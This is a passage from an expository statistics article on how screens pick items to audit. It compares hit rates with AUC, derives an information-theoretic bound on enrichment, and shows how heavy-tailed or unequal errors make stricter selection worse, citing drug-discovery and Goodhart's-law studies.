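where BR is the base rate and SR the selection ratio. With both at 5% and a validity of 0.5, this implies a hit rate of 52%. The Taylor–Russell model gives 24%. The formula is exact if r is the correlation between the two yes-or-no outcomes, being selected and being satisfactory. But validity normally means the correlation between the underlying scores and performance, which is larger, and using it in the formula overstates the benefit of the test.

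### Why a good average ranking can mislead

Developers often summarize a screen by its AUC, the area under the curve that plots its sensitivity against its false-positive rate. The AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative, with ties counting as half. Random scores have an AUC of 0.5, a perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and the normal-score screen has an AUC of 0.86.

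An inspector with 100 audits and 10,000 items can't infer her hit rate from that number. Consider three screens at 1% prevalence:

- A flag with 80% sensitivity and a 5% false-positive rate, as in the earlier example. Its AUC is 0.875.
- The normal-score screen, in which every positive gets a boost of 1.5 on average. Its AUC is 0.856.
- A screen that finds some positives easy and others hard. Negatives again have normal scores with mean 0, but 40% of the positives have a mean of 3 and the rest a mean of only 1.05, all with the same spread. Its AUC is also 0.856.

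| Oversampling ratio | Hit rate: flag | Hit rate: even boost | Hit rate: easy and hard positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8% | 6% | 6% |
| 100 | 14% | 18% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 14% | 41% | 92% |

The flag has the highest AUC and is the best of the three in a small pool, but it is far worse than the other two in a large one. The two graded screens have the same AUC, and their hit rates are almost equal at an oversampling ratio of 10, but at 1,000 one finds more than twice as many positives as the other. The better screen gains its advantage from the easy positives, which it often scores above nearly all the negatives. It ranks the hard positives less well than the other screen does, but the inspector has too few audits to reach most of them anyway.

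AUC doesn't reflect this because it averages the screen's sensitivity over false-positive rates from 0 to 100%. With 10,000 items and 100 audits, the inspector's list can include at most about 1% of the negatives. The part of the curve that describes her list therefore contributes at most about 0.01 to the AUC.

In a more extreme case, a screen ranks 20 of the 100 positives first and orders everything else at random. Its AUC is only 0.6, but auditing the top 100 items finds about 21 positives, more than with the normal-score screen. In another, the screen ranks 100 negatives first, then all the positives, then the remaining negatives. Its AUC is 0.99, but auditing the top 100 items finds no positives.

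In *Ranking the Best Instances*, Clémençon and Vayatis (2007) show that picking out the top items and then calculating the AUC among them doesn't achieve the goal of ranking the best items well. They develop alternatives to AUC that focus on the top of the list, and they treat choosing the items as a classification problem in which the number labelled positive is fixed.

AUC has some advantages over the hit rate. It doesn't depend on prevalence, so a developer can calculate it on a test set with an artificial mix of positives and negatives. It also uses the whole pool, which makes it a steadier measurement. If a screen averages 18 hits per 100 audits, chance will often move the count by four either way, so a single list of 100 can't reliably separate it from a screen that averages 22. Comparing hit rates therefore requires several test sets or a large difference between the screens.

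### Judging a screen by hits per plate

In *One size does not fit all*, a drug-discovery commentary in the *Journal of Cheminformatics*, Wellnitz, Jain and colleagues (2025) judged virtual-screening models by how many of each model's 128 top-ranked compounds were active. They chose 128 because that many compounds fit on one standard 1,536-well laboratory plate when chemists test each at 11 concentrations.

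They used five public datasets, each with laboratory results for about 270,000 to 350,000 compounds, of which 0.6% to 4% were active. They trained models on 80% of each dataset and used them to rank the remaining 20%, repeating this with ten random splits. There were roughly 420 to 550 ranked compounds for each place on the plate, an oversampling ratio between those in the second and third rows of the normal-score table.

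For each dataset they trained some models on all the training data and others on a "balanced" version, which they made by removing inactive compounds until there were as many actives as inactives. Balancing was common practice in the field. The table gives the average results for models built from decision trees.

| Dataset | Hits expected from 128 random compounds | AUC, balanced | AUC, all data | Hits in top 128, balanced | Hits in top 128, all data |
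|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 485314 | 1.8 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 58 | 90 |
| 485341 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 6 | 12 |
| 504466 | 1.7 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 55 | 91 |
| 624202 | 1.4 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 20 | 40 |
| 651820 | 5.1 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 63 | 99 |

The AUCs differ by no more than 0.02, but the models trained on all the data find 56% to 106% more actives. All the models beat random selection by a wide margin. Their hit rates would probably be lower on a new chemical library, because the test compounds came from the same collections as the training compounds.

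The contrast is sharper in the study's supplement, where Wellnitz and colleagues repeat the comparison with neural networks. On dataset 504466, both networks had an AUC of 0.90, but the one trained on balanced data ranked 36 actives in the top 128, while the one trained on all the data ranked 91. (If the scores of actives and inactives were normally distributed with equal spread, that AUC would give about 76.) On dataset 485314, the network with the lower AUC (0.81 versus 0.85) found more actives (73 versus 53).

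Another popular measure, *balanced accuracy*, wrongly favoured the balanced models on all five datasets. It is the average of the share of actives and the share of inactives that a model labels correctly. Wellnitz and colleagues labelled a compound active if the model gave it a probability above 50%. Because actives are rare, a model trained on all the data rarely gives such a high probability, so it labels most actives as inactive. This doesn't matter to a chemist who picks the 128 compounds with the highest probabilities.

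Wellnitz and colleagues attribute the poor results of balancing to training the models on data in which actives are far more common than in the library they later rank. This can't be the whole explanation, because by Bayes' rule a change in prevalence multiplies every compound's odds by the same factor, which doesn't change an accurate ranking. The loss of data probably matters more. In dataset 485314, inactives outnumber actives by 70 to 1, so balancing discards about 69 of every 70 inactive compounds. The model then has far fewer chances to learn which inactive compounds look like active ones, and these are the inactives most likely to take up places on the plate.

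Chemists already had a measure designed for this problem, BEDROC, which gives more weight to actives near the top of the list. A parameter, α, controls how quickly the weight declines further down. With α set to 20, BEDROC was higher for the balanced model on two of the five datasets, even though that model found only about half as many actives in the top 128. This is probably because the setting still gives far too much weight to compounds too low on the list to be tested. The weight declines exponentially, but the top 0.2% of the list, roughly what fits on the plate, gets only about 4% of it. Even with α at 100, the share is about 20%. Wellnitz and colleagues recommend replacing such measures with a count of the hits among as many top-ranked compounds as the laboratory intends to test.

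## How screening information limits the hit rate

Two screens with the same AUC can have very different hit rates at the top of the list. Lei You's *Epistemic Throughput* instead summarizes a screen by the average amount of information it gives about an item, and derives from this an upper limit on the hit rate that holds for any choice of audits and any distribution of scores. The limit is loose when positives are rare, and most of this section explains how far real yields fall below it and why.

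### Measuring information in bits

Information theory measures uncertainty by *entropy*. If an item has probability p of being positive, the entropy in bits is

H(p) = p log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) log₂(1/(1 − p)).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. An item from a pool with 1% prevalence has much less, because an inspector who always guesses "negative" is right 99% of the time. Learning that the item is positive provides log₂(100), or 6.6 bits, but this happens only 1% of the time. Learning that it is negative provides 0.014 bits, so the item's entropy, which is the weighted average, is 0.081 bits. A pool of 10,000 independent items has about 808 bits of entropy, close to the 804 yes-or-no tests that group testing needs to identify 100 positives among 10,000.

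*Mutual information* is the average fall in entropy when the inspector sees the screening result. Its value for a single item is the *screening information*, J, which ranges from zero for a useless screen to H(p) for a perfect one.

If the flag has 80% sensitivity and a 5% false-positive rate, a flagged item has a 13.9% chance of being positive. Its entropy rises from 0.081 to 0.58 bits, so the inspector is less certain about that item than she was before. But 94% of items get no flag, and their entropy falls to 0.022 bits. The average over all items falls to 0.054 bits, so J is 0.027 bits, about a third of the original uncertainty.

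The proof also needs *relative entropy*, which compares one probability with another. For a hit rate h and a prevalence p it is

d(h‖p) = h log₂(h/p) + (1 − h) log₂((1 − h)/(1 − p)).

This relative entropy is zero when the hit rate equals the prevalence and grows as they move apart. It is the average evidence per audit, in bits, that the audited items were not picked at random. For flagged items it is 0.355 bits, and for unflagged items, which are positive slightly less often than average, it is 0.0067 bits. Weighting these by the shares of flagged and unflagged items gives 0.0575 × 0.355 + 0.9425 × 0.0067 ≈ 0.027 bits, which matches the mutual information because mutual information always equals this weighted average.

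### The model

In You's model, each of K items is positive with probability p, independently of the others, and has its own screening result. The inspector sees all K results and audits at most B items. Her choice can depend on every result and on chance, for example if she breaks ties by tossing a coin. An audit always reveals whether the item is positive.

Suppose a historian skims catalogue entries for 10,000 letters and reads 100 of the letters, hoping to learn why a treaty failed. The positives are the letters that bear on the treaty, but she wants more from the audits than a count of them. Reading a positive gives her, on average, v bits of information about her question, and reading any other letter gives her none. The mathematics is the same for the reader You has in mind, who faces the many claims and documents that generative AI can easily turn up.

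The model measures success by *log-loss*, which penalizes a forecaster log₂(1/q) bits when she gave probability q to what turned out to be true. Her lowest possible average penalty is the entropy that remains after the audits. "Epistemic throughput" is the reduction in that entropy.

### Proof of the limit

Let S record whether the inspector audits a given item. She decides this from the screening results, so S can't tell her more about the item than the results did. This is the *data-processing inequality*: processing data never adds information about the thing the data describe. The mutual information between S and the item's type is therefore at most J. (Because she ranks the whole pool, the decision also depends on the scores of other items. When items are independent, those scores carry no information about this one.)

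The mutual information of S is also a weighted average of relative entropies, like that of the flag. The inspector audits a share B/K of the pool, with hit rate h, and leaves the rest, in which a share h′ is positive. So

(B/K) × d(h‖p) + (1 − B/K) × d(h′‖p) ≤ J.

Neither term can be negative. Dropping the second and multiplying by K/B leaves

d(h‖p) ≤ J × K/B.

The right-hand side is the screening information for the whole pool, KJ bits, divided by the number of audits. A larger pool raises the limit because the inspector can gather information about many items and use it to choose a few.

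The last step turns relative entropy into a hit rate. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, says in this case that d(h‖p) is at least (2/ln 2) × (h − p)². Combining the two gives the enrichment bound:

hit rate ≤ p + √((ln 2/2) × J × K/B).

The first term is the hit rate from random auditing. The second is the most that the screen can add, and it grows with the square root of the oversampling ratio. To double the second term, the inspector would have to screen four times as many items or use a screen that provides four times as much information.

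### From hits to knowledge gained

An audited positive adds at most v bits to what the inspector knows about her question, and an audited negative adds nothing. It can add less than v if it repeats what earlier positives told her. The total gain is therefore at most v times the expected number of positives, which is B times the hit rate:

total gain ≤ v × [Bp + √((ln 2/2) × J × K × B)].

This is called the "JaKoB" scaling law, after the letters under the root. If each positive settles a separate yes-or-no question with even odds, v is 1 and the gain in bits equals the number of positives found.

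Solving the inequality for B gives the fewest audits that could produce a target gain. Let g be the target divided by v, which is the number of positives she needs, and let a = √((ln 2/2) × J × K). Then

B ≥ [√(a² + 4pg) − a]² / (4p²).

If the screen is useless, a is zero and this reduces to g/p, the number of random audits she would need. Finding 20 positives in the usual pool of 10,000 would then take 2,000 audits.

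Even a very weak screen lowers the number of audits required. If J is 0.0001 bits, about an eighth of one percent of the uncertainty in each item, the formula gives a minimum of 581 audits. With normally distributed scores, a screen with this J raises the average positive's score by only 0.12 standard deviations and needs about 1,690 audits.

For a stronger screen, the formula gives an impossibly low answer. With the normal-score screen from the previous section, whose J is about 0.016 bits, it requires only 8 audits to find 20 positives. Each audit can find at most one positive, so finding 20 takes at least 20 audits, and with that screen it takes about 115.

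### How loose the limit is

At 1% prevalence, the normal-score screen (in which positives score 1.5 standard deviations higher on average) has a J of 0.0157 bits. With 10,000 items and 100 audits, the screening information comes to 1.57 bits per audit. The square-root bound is then

0.01 + √(0.3466 × 1.57) ≈ 0.75.

The step before Pinsker's inequality gives a much lower limit of 38%, the hit rate at which d(h‖p) reaches 1.57 bits. The screen's true hit rate is 18%. The table gives the same comparison for other oversampling ratios.

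| Oversampling ratio | Square-root bound | Relative-entropy limit | True hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24% | 8% | 6% |
| 100 | 75% | 38% | 18% |
| 1,000 | Above 100% | 100% | 41% |

In the first row, the square-root bound doesn't help because the counting ceiling is already 10%. For this screen, the square-root bound is below both the counting ceiling and 100% only when the oversampling ratio is between about 56 and 180. The bound is more useful for weak screens. When J is 0.0001 bits, that range is about 2 to 28,000.

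Much of the excess at a ratio of 100 comes from Pinsker's inequality, which uses the same constant for every prevalence. The constant suits a prevalence of one half. Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz (2017), in *Fano's inequality for random variables*, give a short proof of a sharper version, which Ordentlich and Weinberger had published in 2005. In natural units (where a bit is worth ln 2), it replaces Pinsker's constant of 2 with

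ln((1 − p)/p) / (1 − 2p),

which is 4.7 at 1% prevalence. This lowers the limit at a ratio of 100 from 75% to 49%. The new constant is the largest that works for all hit rates, but it is exact only when the hit rate is 1 − p, or 99% here. At lower hit rates it still gives some ground away.

Another inequality in the same paper does better in this example, and its proof is just as short. Relative entropy is at least h × log₂(1/p) minus the entropy of the hit rate, and that entropy is never more than 1 bit. Rearranging gives

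hit rate ≤ (J × K/B + 1) / log₂(1/p).

At a ratio of 100, this limit is 2.57 divided by 6.64, or 39%, almost the same as the exact relative-entropy limit. Identifying a positive takes about 6.6 bits when one item in a hundred is positive, and the screen supplies 157 bits for the whole pool, enough to identify about 24 positives. The extra bit per audit allows for a list that is only partly right and raises the limit to 39 positives. This limit grows linearly with the oversampling ratio rather than with its square root. At a ratio of 10 it is 17%, too loose to be useful when the exact limit is 8%, because one extra bit per audit is far too large an allowance at that ratio.

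### Why the same information can give different hit rates

Even the relative-entropy limit is twice the true hit rate of the normal-score screen. A little of the difference arises because the proof dropped the term for unaudited items. Keeping that term lowers the limit from 38% to 36%.

Another screen with the same J reaches a hit rate of 36%, so no argument that uses only J, the prevalence and the oversampling ratio can put the upper limit below that. This other screen flags items with a sensitivity of 36% and a false-positive rate of 0.65%. It flags 1% of the pool, which is exactly what the inspector can audit, and provides nothing beyond the flag, so all its information helps her choose what to audit.

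The normal-score screen spreads its information more widely. It separates items with a 0.1% chance of being positive from items with a 1% chance, and it ranks the items within her list of 100, but she doesn't use either distinction. Once she reduces each score to a decision to audit or not, only 0.0057 of the original 0.0157 bits remain. The data-processing inequality allows for this loss but doesn't determine its size.

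The previous section's three screens also differ in how much of their information they put to use:

| Screen | J (bits) | Relative-entropy limit at a ratio of 100 | True hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag (80% sensitivity, 5% false positives) | 0.027 | 55% | 14% |
| Normal scores, even boost | 0.016 | 38% | 18% |
| Normal scores, easy and hard positives | 0.022 | 48% | 33% |

The flag gives the most information but finds the fewest positives, because it marks almost six times as many items as the inspector can audit and doesn't rank them. Like AUC, J averages over the whole pool, so a developer who used it to choose among these screens would pick the worst one for this inspector.

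### Weak screens

The upper limit can be attained up to a constant factor when the screen is weak. As You proves in a companion result, auditing the highest scores then produces a gain of the same form, √(JKB), with a smaller constant.

The result models a screen as a change to an item's log-odds, the logarithm of the odds that the item is positive. Each item starts at the log-odds for the whole pool, and the screen adds εG, where ε is the strength of the screen and G is a score with mean 0, standard deviation 1 and a finite third moment. The result concerns the limit as ε shrinks towards zero.

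When ε is small, a change in log-odds changes a probability by p(1 − p) times as much. An item with score G therefore has a probability of about p + p(1 − p)εG. If m is the average score among the audited items, the hit rate is about

p + p(1 − p) × ε × m.

The screening information is about p(1 − p)ε²/(2 ln 2), so it grows with the square of the strength. Using this to replace ε gives

hit rate ≈ p + √(2 ln 2 × p(1 − p) × J) × m.

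Doubling the strength of a weak screen doubles the extra hits but quadruples the information J, so the extra hits grow with the square root of J. A tiny amount of information can therefore be worth having. In the example with a J of 0.0001 bits, auditing the top 1% gives a hit rate of 1.36%, which is over a third more positives than random auditing finds. The approximation gives 1.31%, and the square-root bound allows up to 6.9%.

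Together, the two results show that the extra yield shrinks with √J as screens get weaker, as in the upper bound. You presents them as showing that the square-root law is tight, but the theorem can't confirm that the gain grows with the square root of the oversampling ratio, K/B, because it holds that ratio fixed while the pool and the audit budget grow together. At a fixed ratio, √(JKB) is just a constant times B√J.

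The constant depends on the ratio K/B. In You's formula, the achievable gain is √(JKB) multiplied by √(2 ln 2 × p(1 − p) × B/K) × m. The factor √(B/K) cancels the apparent growth from √(K/B). That leaves m, the average score of the audited items, so a larger pool is worthwhile only if it increases m.

### The constants when positives are rare

For any score with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the average score of the top B items out of K can be at most √(K/B − 1) in a large pool. A score reaches this maximum if it takes one high value for exactly the share of items that the inspector can audit and one low value for all the others, as the well-matched flag does.

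Putting that maximum into the weak-screen formula gives the most that any weak screen can add to the hit rate, which is slightly less than

√(2 ln 2 × p(1 − p) × J × K/B).

The upper bound allows √((ln 2/2) × J × K/B). Dividing the first by the second leaves

2√(p(1 − p)).

At 50% prevalence, a perfectly matched weak screen can add as much to the hit rate as the upper bound allows. At 10% prevalence it can add only 0.6 of that amount, at 1% a fifth, and at 0.1% about a sixteenth. The bound is therefore loosest in searches for rare things, which most need a screen.

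Normal scores do worse than the matched flag. At 1% prevalence and a ratio of 100, the bound on the extra hit rate is about 19 times what a very weak normal-score screen achieves. This gap is the product of a factor of five from the prevalence and a factor of a little under four from the shape of the scores.

### Score tails and diminishing returns

How fast the average top score grows with the pool depends on the *tail* of the score distribution, its extreme upper end. For normal scores, the average is close to √(2 ln(K/B)) when K/B is large. Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, prove that the average never exceeds this value for normal scores, or for any scores whose tails are no heavier in a certain technical sense.

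Russo and Zou studied a different problem, in which selection does harm. An analyst calculates many noisy estimates and reports one of the largest, which is probably large partly because of luck. They show that the average exaggeration is at most the noise's standard deviation times √(2I), where I is the mutual information, in natural units, between the estimates and the choice of which to report. If the analyst picks at random from the top B of K estimates, I is at most ln(K/B), which gives the limit above. The same mathematics applies to the inspector's scores, except that her high scores partly reflect real differences.

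The average top score grows faster with K/B when the scores have a heavier tail. You's example is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance of exceeding x is x^(−ν) for x of at least 1, so a smaller ν means a heavier tail. For ν above 3, the average top score grows in proportion to (K/B)^(1/ν). The table compares normal scores with Pareto scores for ν = 4, after rescaling both to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

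| Oversampling ratio | Average top score, normal | √(2 ln(K/B)) | Average top score, Pareto (ν = 4) | Highest possible average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 6.1 | 9.9 |
| 1,000 | 3.4 | 3.7 | 13.1 | 31.6 |
| 10,000 | 4.0 | 4.3 | 25.5 | 100 |

For a weak screen, the extra hit rate is proportional to these averages. Going from 10 items per audit to 10,000 requires a thousand times as much screening, but multiplies the extra hits by only about 2.3 with normal scores and nearly 12 with the Pareto scores. The last column would multiply them by more than 30, but it describes a different flag in each row, and no single score distribution can match every row. The weak-screen theorem requires a finite third moment, which restricts ν to values above 3. The Pareto average then grows more slowly than the cube root of the ratio. For any fixed distribution with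 a finite variance, the average eventually becomes much smaller than the square root of the ratio.

A heavy tail here means that the screen occasionally produces overwhelming evidence that an item is positive. An example is a test that usually finds little evidence but sometimes finds a signed confession. The heavy tail must be in the strength of the evidence, because heavy-tailed errors can fill the top of the list with negatives.

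You concludes that light-tailed scores, such as normal ones, give only logarithmic gains from more screening (the "Gaussian trap" in one of the paper's figures). This is right for weak screens but too pessimistic for stronger ones. The normal-score screen in the main example had hit rates of 6%, 18%, 41% and 66% at the four ratios in the table. The gain in hit rate from screening grew about thirteenfold from the first ratio to the last, while the average top score of a standard normal distribution a little more than doubled.

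This happens because adding a fixed amount to an item's score multiplies its odds by a fixed factor. In that example, each additional 0.46 points doubles the odds. When the whole range of scores changes the odds by only a few percent, doubling the score roughly doubles the small change in probability. But when a high score multiplies the odds by 10, a slightly higher one multiplies them by 20, so the hit rate climbs quickly until it approaches 100%, even though the scores hardly rise. In the main example at a ratio of 100, the weak-screen formula gives a hit rate of 5%, while the true rate is 18%.

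The paper's practical test works for both kinds of screen. If doubling the pool doesn't noticeably improve the best few candidates, more screening probably won't help much. When an inspector with 100 audits screens 20,000 items instead of 10,000, her hit rate rises from 18% to 24% with the main example's screen, but only from 1.36% to 1.39% with the very weak one. She needs accurate probabilities for this test, because the highest raw score rises by about the same amount in both cases.

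### The simulation and its limits

You's simulations, mentioned in the previous section, use pools of 10,000 items and screens of four strengths, with AUCs of about 0.55, 0.70, 0.79 and 0.90. The gain from auditing the highest-scoring items matches the exact formula and stays below both the square-root bound and the yield of a perfect screen. As in the example above, the weak-screen formula increasingly underestimates the gain as the screens improve.

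The simulation confirms that the formulas describe the model in pools of realistic size. It can't test whether real screens fit the model, because the scores come from the logistic equation that the theory assumes. The four pools may also differ in prevalence, because the equation adds a mean-zero score to the log-odds for 1%, which raises some probabilities by more than it lowers others. With normal scores and an AUC of 0.90, the average probability would be about 4.7% rather than 1%.

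Independence between items is the assumption most likely to fail in practice, and the bound can fail when it does. Suppose the 10,000 items come in groups of ten copies, and the normal-score screen makes a separate random error on each copy. The inspector can average the ten scores in each group, which removes most of the noise, and audit the ten groups with the highest averages. Her hit rate is then above 90%, although the bound calculated from J for a single score is 75%. The bound is too low because this J leaves out the information about each item in the other nine scores. Real pools often contain related items, such as several tax returns from one business or chemically similar compounds in a library of molecules.

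Shared errors have the opposite effect. If the screen makes the same mistake on all ten copies, the other nine scores add no information, and one mistake can waste ten audits.

The model also has no adversary, but You notes that people who produce records may learn to imitate the features that a screen rewards. A tax office could measure J on last year's returns and find that this year's evaders have changed what they declare. The bound would still apply to this year's J, but the office wouldn't know that value until it had done more audits.

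Screening and auditing also happen in a single round, so the inspector can't use early audits to guide later ones, as she can in active search. J excludes what those audits would reveal about similar items. You lists sequential choice, audits of different costs and correlated evidence as open problems. The assumption that an audit always identifies a positive correctly also matters, because a mistaken audit can miss a positive that the screen ranked first.

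## When errors crowd the top of the list

In the normal-score example, the hit rate keeps rising as the pool grows, but this depends on what kind of errors the screen makes. If the screen occasionally makes very large errors, a big pool contains many negatives with very high scores that fill the top of the list. Screening more items then stops raising the hit rate, or even lowers it, although the new items are no worse than the old ones.

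### Normal, Laplace and Student-t errors

Suppose an item's true value is 1 if it is positive and 0 if it is negative, and its score is the true value plus a random error. The error has the same distribution for positives and negatives, with probability density f. An item with score s is then either a positive with an error of s − 1 or a negative with an error of s, so the likelihood ratio of the score is

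L(s) = f(s − 1)/f(s).

A score of 10, for example, means that either a positive had an error of 9 or a negative had an error of 10. The score is strong evidence only if errors of 10 are much rarer than errors of 9. Three common distributions give three different answers:

- Normal errors with standard deviation σ give L(s) = exp((2s − 1)/(2σ²)), which grows without limit.
- Laplace errors have density exp(−|x|/b)/(2b), where b is the scale. Each extra unit of error is rarer by the same factor, so L is e^(1/b) for every score above 1.
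- Student-t errors have a heavy tail. With ν degrees of freedom, the density of a large error x falls roughly as x^−(ν+1). An error of 100 is then almost as likely as an error of 99, and L returns to 1.

To compare them fairly, give all three a standard deviation of 0.71. This makes b equal to 0.5 for the Laplace errors, and we take three degrees of freedom for the Student-t errors. The likelihood ratios are:

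| Score | Normal | Laplace | Student-t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.37 | 5.7 | 7.4 | 13.9 |
| 3 | 148 | 7.4 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 180 million | 7.4 | 1.5 |

At 1% prevalence, a likelihood ratio of 7.4 gives odds of 7.4 to 99, so under Laplace errors no item has more than about a 7% chance of being positive. The next table shows the hit rate when the inspector audits the highest scores.

| Oversampling ratio | Hit rate: normal | Hit rate: Laplace | Hit rate: Student-t |
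|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 6% | 7% |
| 25 | 9% | 7% | 10% |
| 100 | 16% | 7% | 6% |
| 1,000 | 36% | 7% | 2.2% |
| 10,000 | 59% | 7% | 1.4% |

Under Laplace errors, the hit rate stops rising at an oversampling ratio of about 14. Beyond that, every item on her list has a score above 1. All such scores are equally good evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 7.4, so the screen can no longer distinguish among the items on the list.

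When the screen's errors follow a Student-t distribution, 100 audits find about 10 positives in a pool of 2,500 but only about 2 in a pool of 100,000. As the pool grows further, the hit rate falls towards the 1% of random auditing. This screen is still the best of the three in the two smaller pools. For a given standard deviation, a heavy-tailed screen makes a few huge errors and many small ones, and the small ones matter more in a small pool. The same screen does worst of the three in a large pool, so an inspector who chose a screen by testing all three on a small pool would choose the wrong one for a large pool.

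Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017), in *When More Selection Is Worse*, identify exactly which errors wipe out the benefit of selection. They call a distribution *long-tailed* if an error that exceeds a very large number c almost certainly exceeds c + 1 too, or c plus any other fixed amount. As the cut-off rises, the hit rate among items above it returns to the prevalence if and only if the errors are long-tailed. The reason is short. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an item above a cut-off c is positive are

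p/(1 − p) × P(error > c − 1)/P(error > c),

and the last fraction approaches 1 precisely when the errors are long-tailed. Student-t, log-normal and Pareto errors all are.

Denrell and his co-authors simulated firms whose performance is skill plus luck. Half of all new firms are skilled, and in each period the worst-performing 10% of firms close and new ones replace them. If a firm keeps the luck it started with, and luck is heavy-tailed, the share of skilled firms rises at first and then falls back almost to one half. In that case, somebody looking for good practices to copy should study firms that have survived 20 periods rather than 100. If every firm draws new luck in each period, the share of skilled firms keeps rising even when luck is heavy-tailed, because the survivors have passed many separate tests. An inspector can likewise use a second screen with independent errors to remove negatives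 that one huge error put at the top of the list.

### Heavy-tailed evidence and heavy-tailed errors

You's finding that heavy-tailed scores make large pools worth screening applies only when the strength of the evidence has a heavy tail. In the Student-t example, scores can reach 100 or more, but the evidence has no heavy tail because the likelihood ratio never exceeds 14.

The inspector can't tell from a histogram of scores which case she is in, because both cases produce a few enormous scores. She has to check whether the items with those scores are positive.

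What the auditor is looking for can also have a heavy tail, if it comes in degrees. A tax office cares how much each taxpayer owes, and its screen might estimate the amount with some error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) study this case in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. Goodhart's law is the saying that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In their main model, the measure is the true value plus an independent error, and they examine how the measure relates to the true value among the items with the highest measurements.

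When true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the errors are exponential, the average true value of the selected items rises and then levels off as selection gets stricter. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this the weak form of Goodhart's law. When the errors follow a power law, which has a much heavier tail, the average rises and then falls sharply to where it would be with no selection, which they call the strong form. But if the true values also follow a power law, with a heavier tail than the errors, the correlation between measurement and true value among the top items approaches 1. A tax office can therefore safely pursue its largest estimates if extreme values are more common among the sums owed than among its errors.

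They also warn that when the measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.9, selecting less than the top 49% may be counter-productive, and that safely selecting the top 1% takes a correlation of 0.99995. These thresholds are sensible for power-law errors but far too strict for light-tailed ones. In the normal-score screen, the hit rate rises all the way to the top 0.01%, even though positives are so rare that the correlation between score and truth is only about 0.15.

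Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove two more general theorems about selecting every item above a threshold. Both assume that the errors are independent of the true values and that the true values have a finite average. They also make these assumptions about the tails:

- In one theorem, the errors are *subexponential*, which means that when the sum of two errors is huge, it is almost always because one of them is huge. The true values must have a clearly lighter tail, by more than a factor of t at large values t. As the threshold rises, the average true value of the selected items then returns to the average of the whole pool.
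- In the other, errors above t + 1 become negligibly rare compared with errors above t, as they do for normal errors, and the true values have no upper limit. The average true value of the selected items then rises without limit.

Laplace errors fall between the cases that the two theorems cover. The theorem on subexponential errors does cover log-normal errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's numerical calculations for log-normal errors suggested that the average true value rises, falls, and then rises to a new high, but they doubted the numbers and left the question open. Even if the second rise is real, the theorem implies that the average must eventually return to that of the pool.

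### A stricter journal with worse papers

Huge errors aren't necessary for stricter selection to do harm. Lagziel and Lehrer (2019), in *A Bias of Screening*, give the example of a journal editor who relies on referees' grades. In truth, 10% of the submitted papers deserve a C+, 40% a B−, 40% a B+ and 10% an A−. Referees grade 80% of papers correctly, 10% two steps too high and 10% two steps too low. The highest grades then look like this:

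| Referees' grade | Share of all papers | True grade |
|---|---|---|
| A+ | 1% | A− |
| A | 4% | B+ |
| A− | 8% | A− |

If the editor accepts only papers graded A or better, she publishes the top 5%, but four fifths of them are really B+ papers. If she also accepts papers graded A−, she publishes the top 13%, and about 70% of them are really A− papers. Lowering the bar raises the average true quality of the papers she publishes from 9.2 to 9.7, on a scale where a B+ is worth 9 and an A− is worth 10.

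B+ papers are four times as common as A− papers, so when the referees overrate a tenth of each group, the overrated B+ papers outnumber the overrated A− papers. The correctly graded A− papers fall just below the stricter cut-off. The editor's best policy is to accept grades of A− and A+ and reject grades of A, since every paper she accepts is then truly an A−. No editor could defend this policy to her authors, which is one reason people use simple cut-offs even when they aren't optimal.

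Lagziel and Lehrer prove that such a reversal is possible for any bounded distribution of true quality, as long as quality varies. For each such distribution, they show that with some independent, symmetric error, one cut-off selects items of nearly the best possible quality while a stricter one does no better than chance. Their proof uses errors that are rare but large enough to lift any item above all the correctly scored ones.

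The inspector's pool of 10,000 items with 100 positives illustrates the proof. Suppose the screen gives nearly every item its true value, 0 or 1, but adds 1.1 to one item in a thousand and subtracts 1.1 from another one in a thousand. About 110 items have scores of 1 or more, and 91% of them are positive. But the ten or so items with the highest scores are those to which the screen added 1.1, and only 1% of them are positive. The inspector therefore finds about 100 positives with 110 audits but usually none with ten, even though the screen scores about 99.8% of the items correctly.

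The theorem says that some error distribution causes a reversal, not that every one does. Lagziel and Lehrer also show that the danger is confined to strict selection: a low enough cut-off, which only weeds out poor items, can be raised without lowering the average. And they give a condition that excludes a reversal altogether, the *monotone likelihood ratio property*. For positives and negatives, it means that the likelihood ratio never falls as the score rises. If quality has more than two levels, the same must hold between any better level and any worse one. The journal's grades lack the property, because a grade of A is worse evidence of a true A− than a grade of A− is. (A weaker condition is enough to prevent a reversal: the average true quality must never fall as the score rises.)

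Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Whether or Where?* that, for independent errors added to a true value, the property holds for every distribution of true values exactly when the logarithm of the error's density is concave, meaning that its graph never bends upwards. Normal and Laplace errors meet this condition, but Student-t errors do not.

### Negatives with more variable scores

Normal errors are safe only if they are equally variable for positives and negatives. Suppose negatives' scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, as before, while positives' scores have mean 1.5 and standard deviation 0.5. This could happen at a tax office if false returns resemble one another while honest returns include a few that look stranger than any false one.

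The likelihood ratio rises to 9 at a score of 2, falls back to 1 at a score of 3.2, and then approaches zero. At 1% prevalence, auditing the highest scores gives a hit rate of 6.5% at an oversampling ratio of 10, 4.6% at 100, and 0.7% at 1,000, which is below the 1% expected from random auditing. Yet this screen has an AUC of 0.91, higher than the normal-score screen's. Auditing the lowest scores first doesn't help, because they belong to negatives too, and the positives are in the middle, around a score of 2.

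Gui and colleagues prove a general version for normal errors whose standard deviation depends on an item's true value. As the pool grows, the highest-scoring item eventually has the true value whose errors vary most. If bad items have the most variable errors, picking the highest scorer ends up worse than picking at random. This happens because a difference in standard deviation affects the probability of an extreme score much more than a difference in means does.

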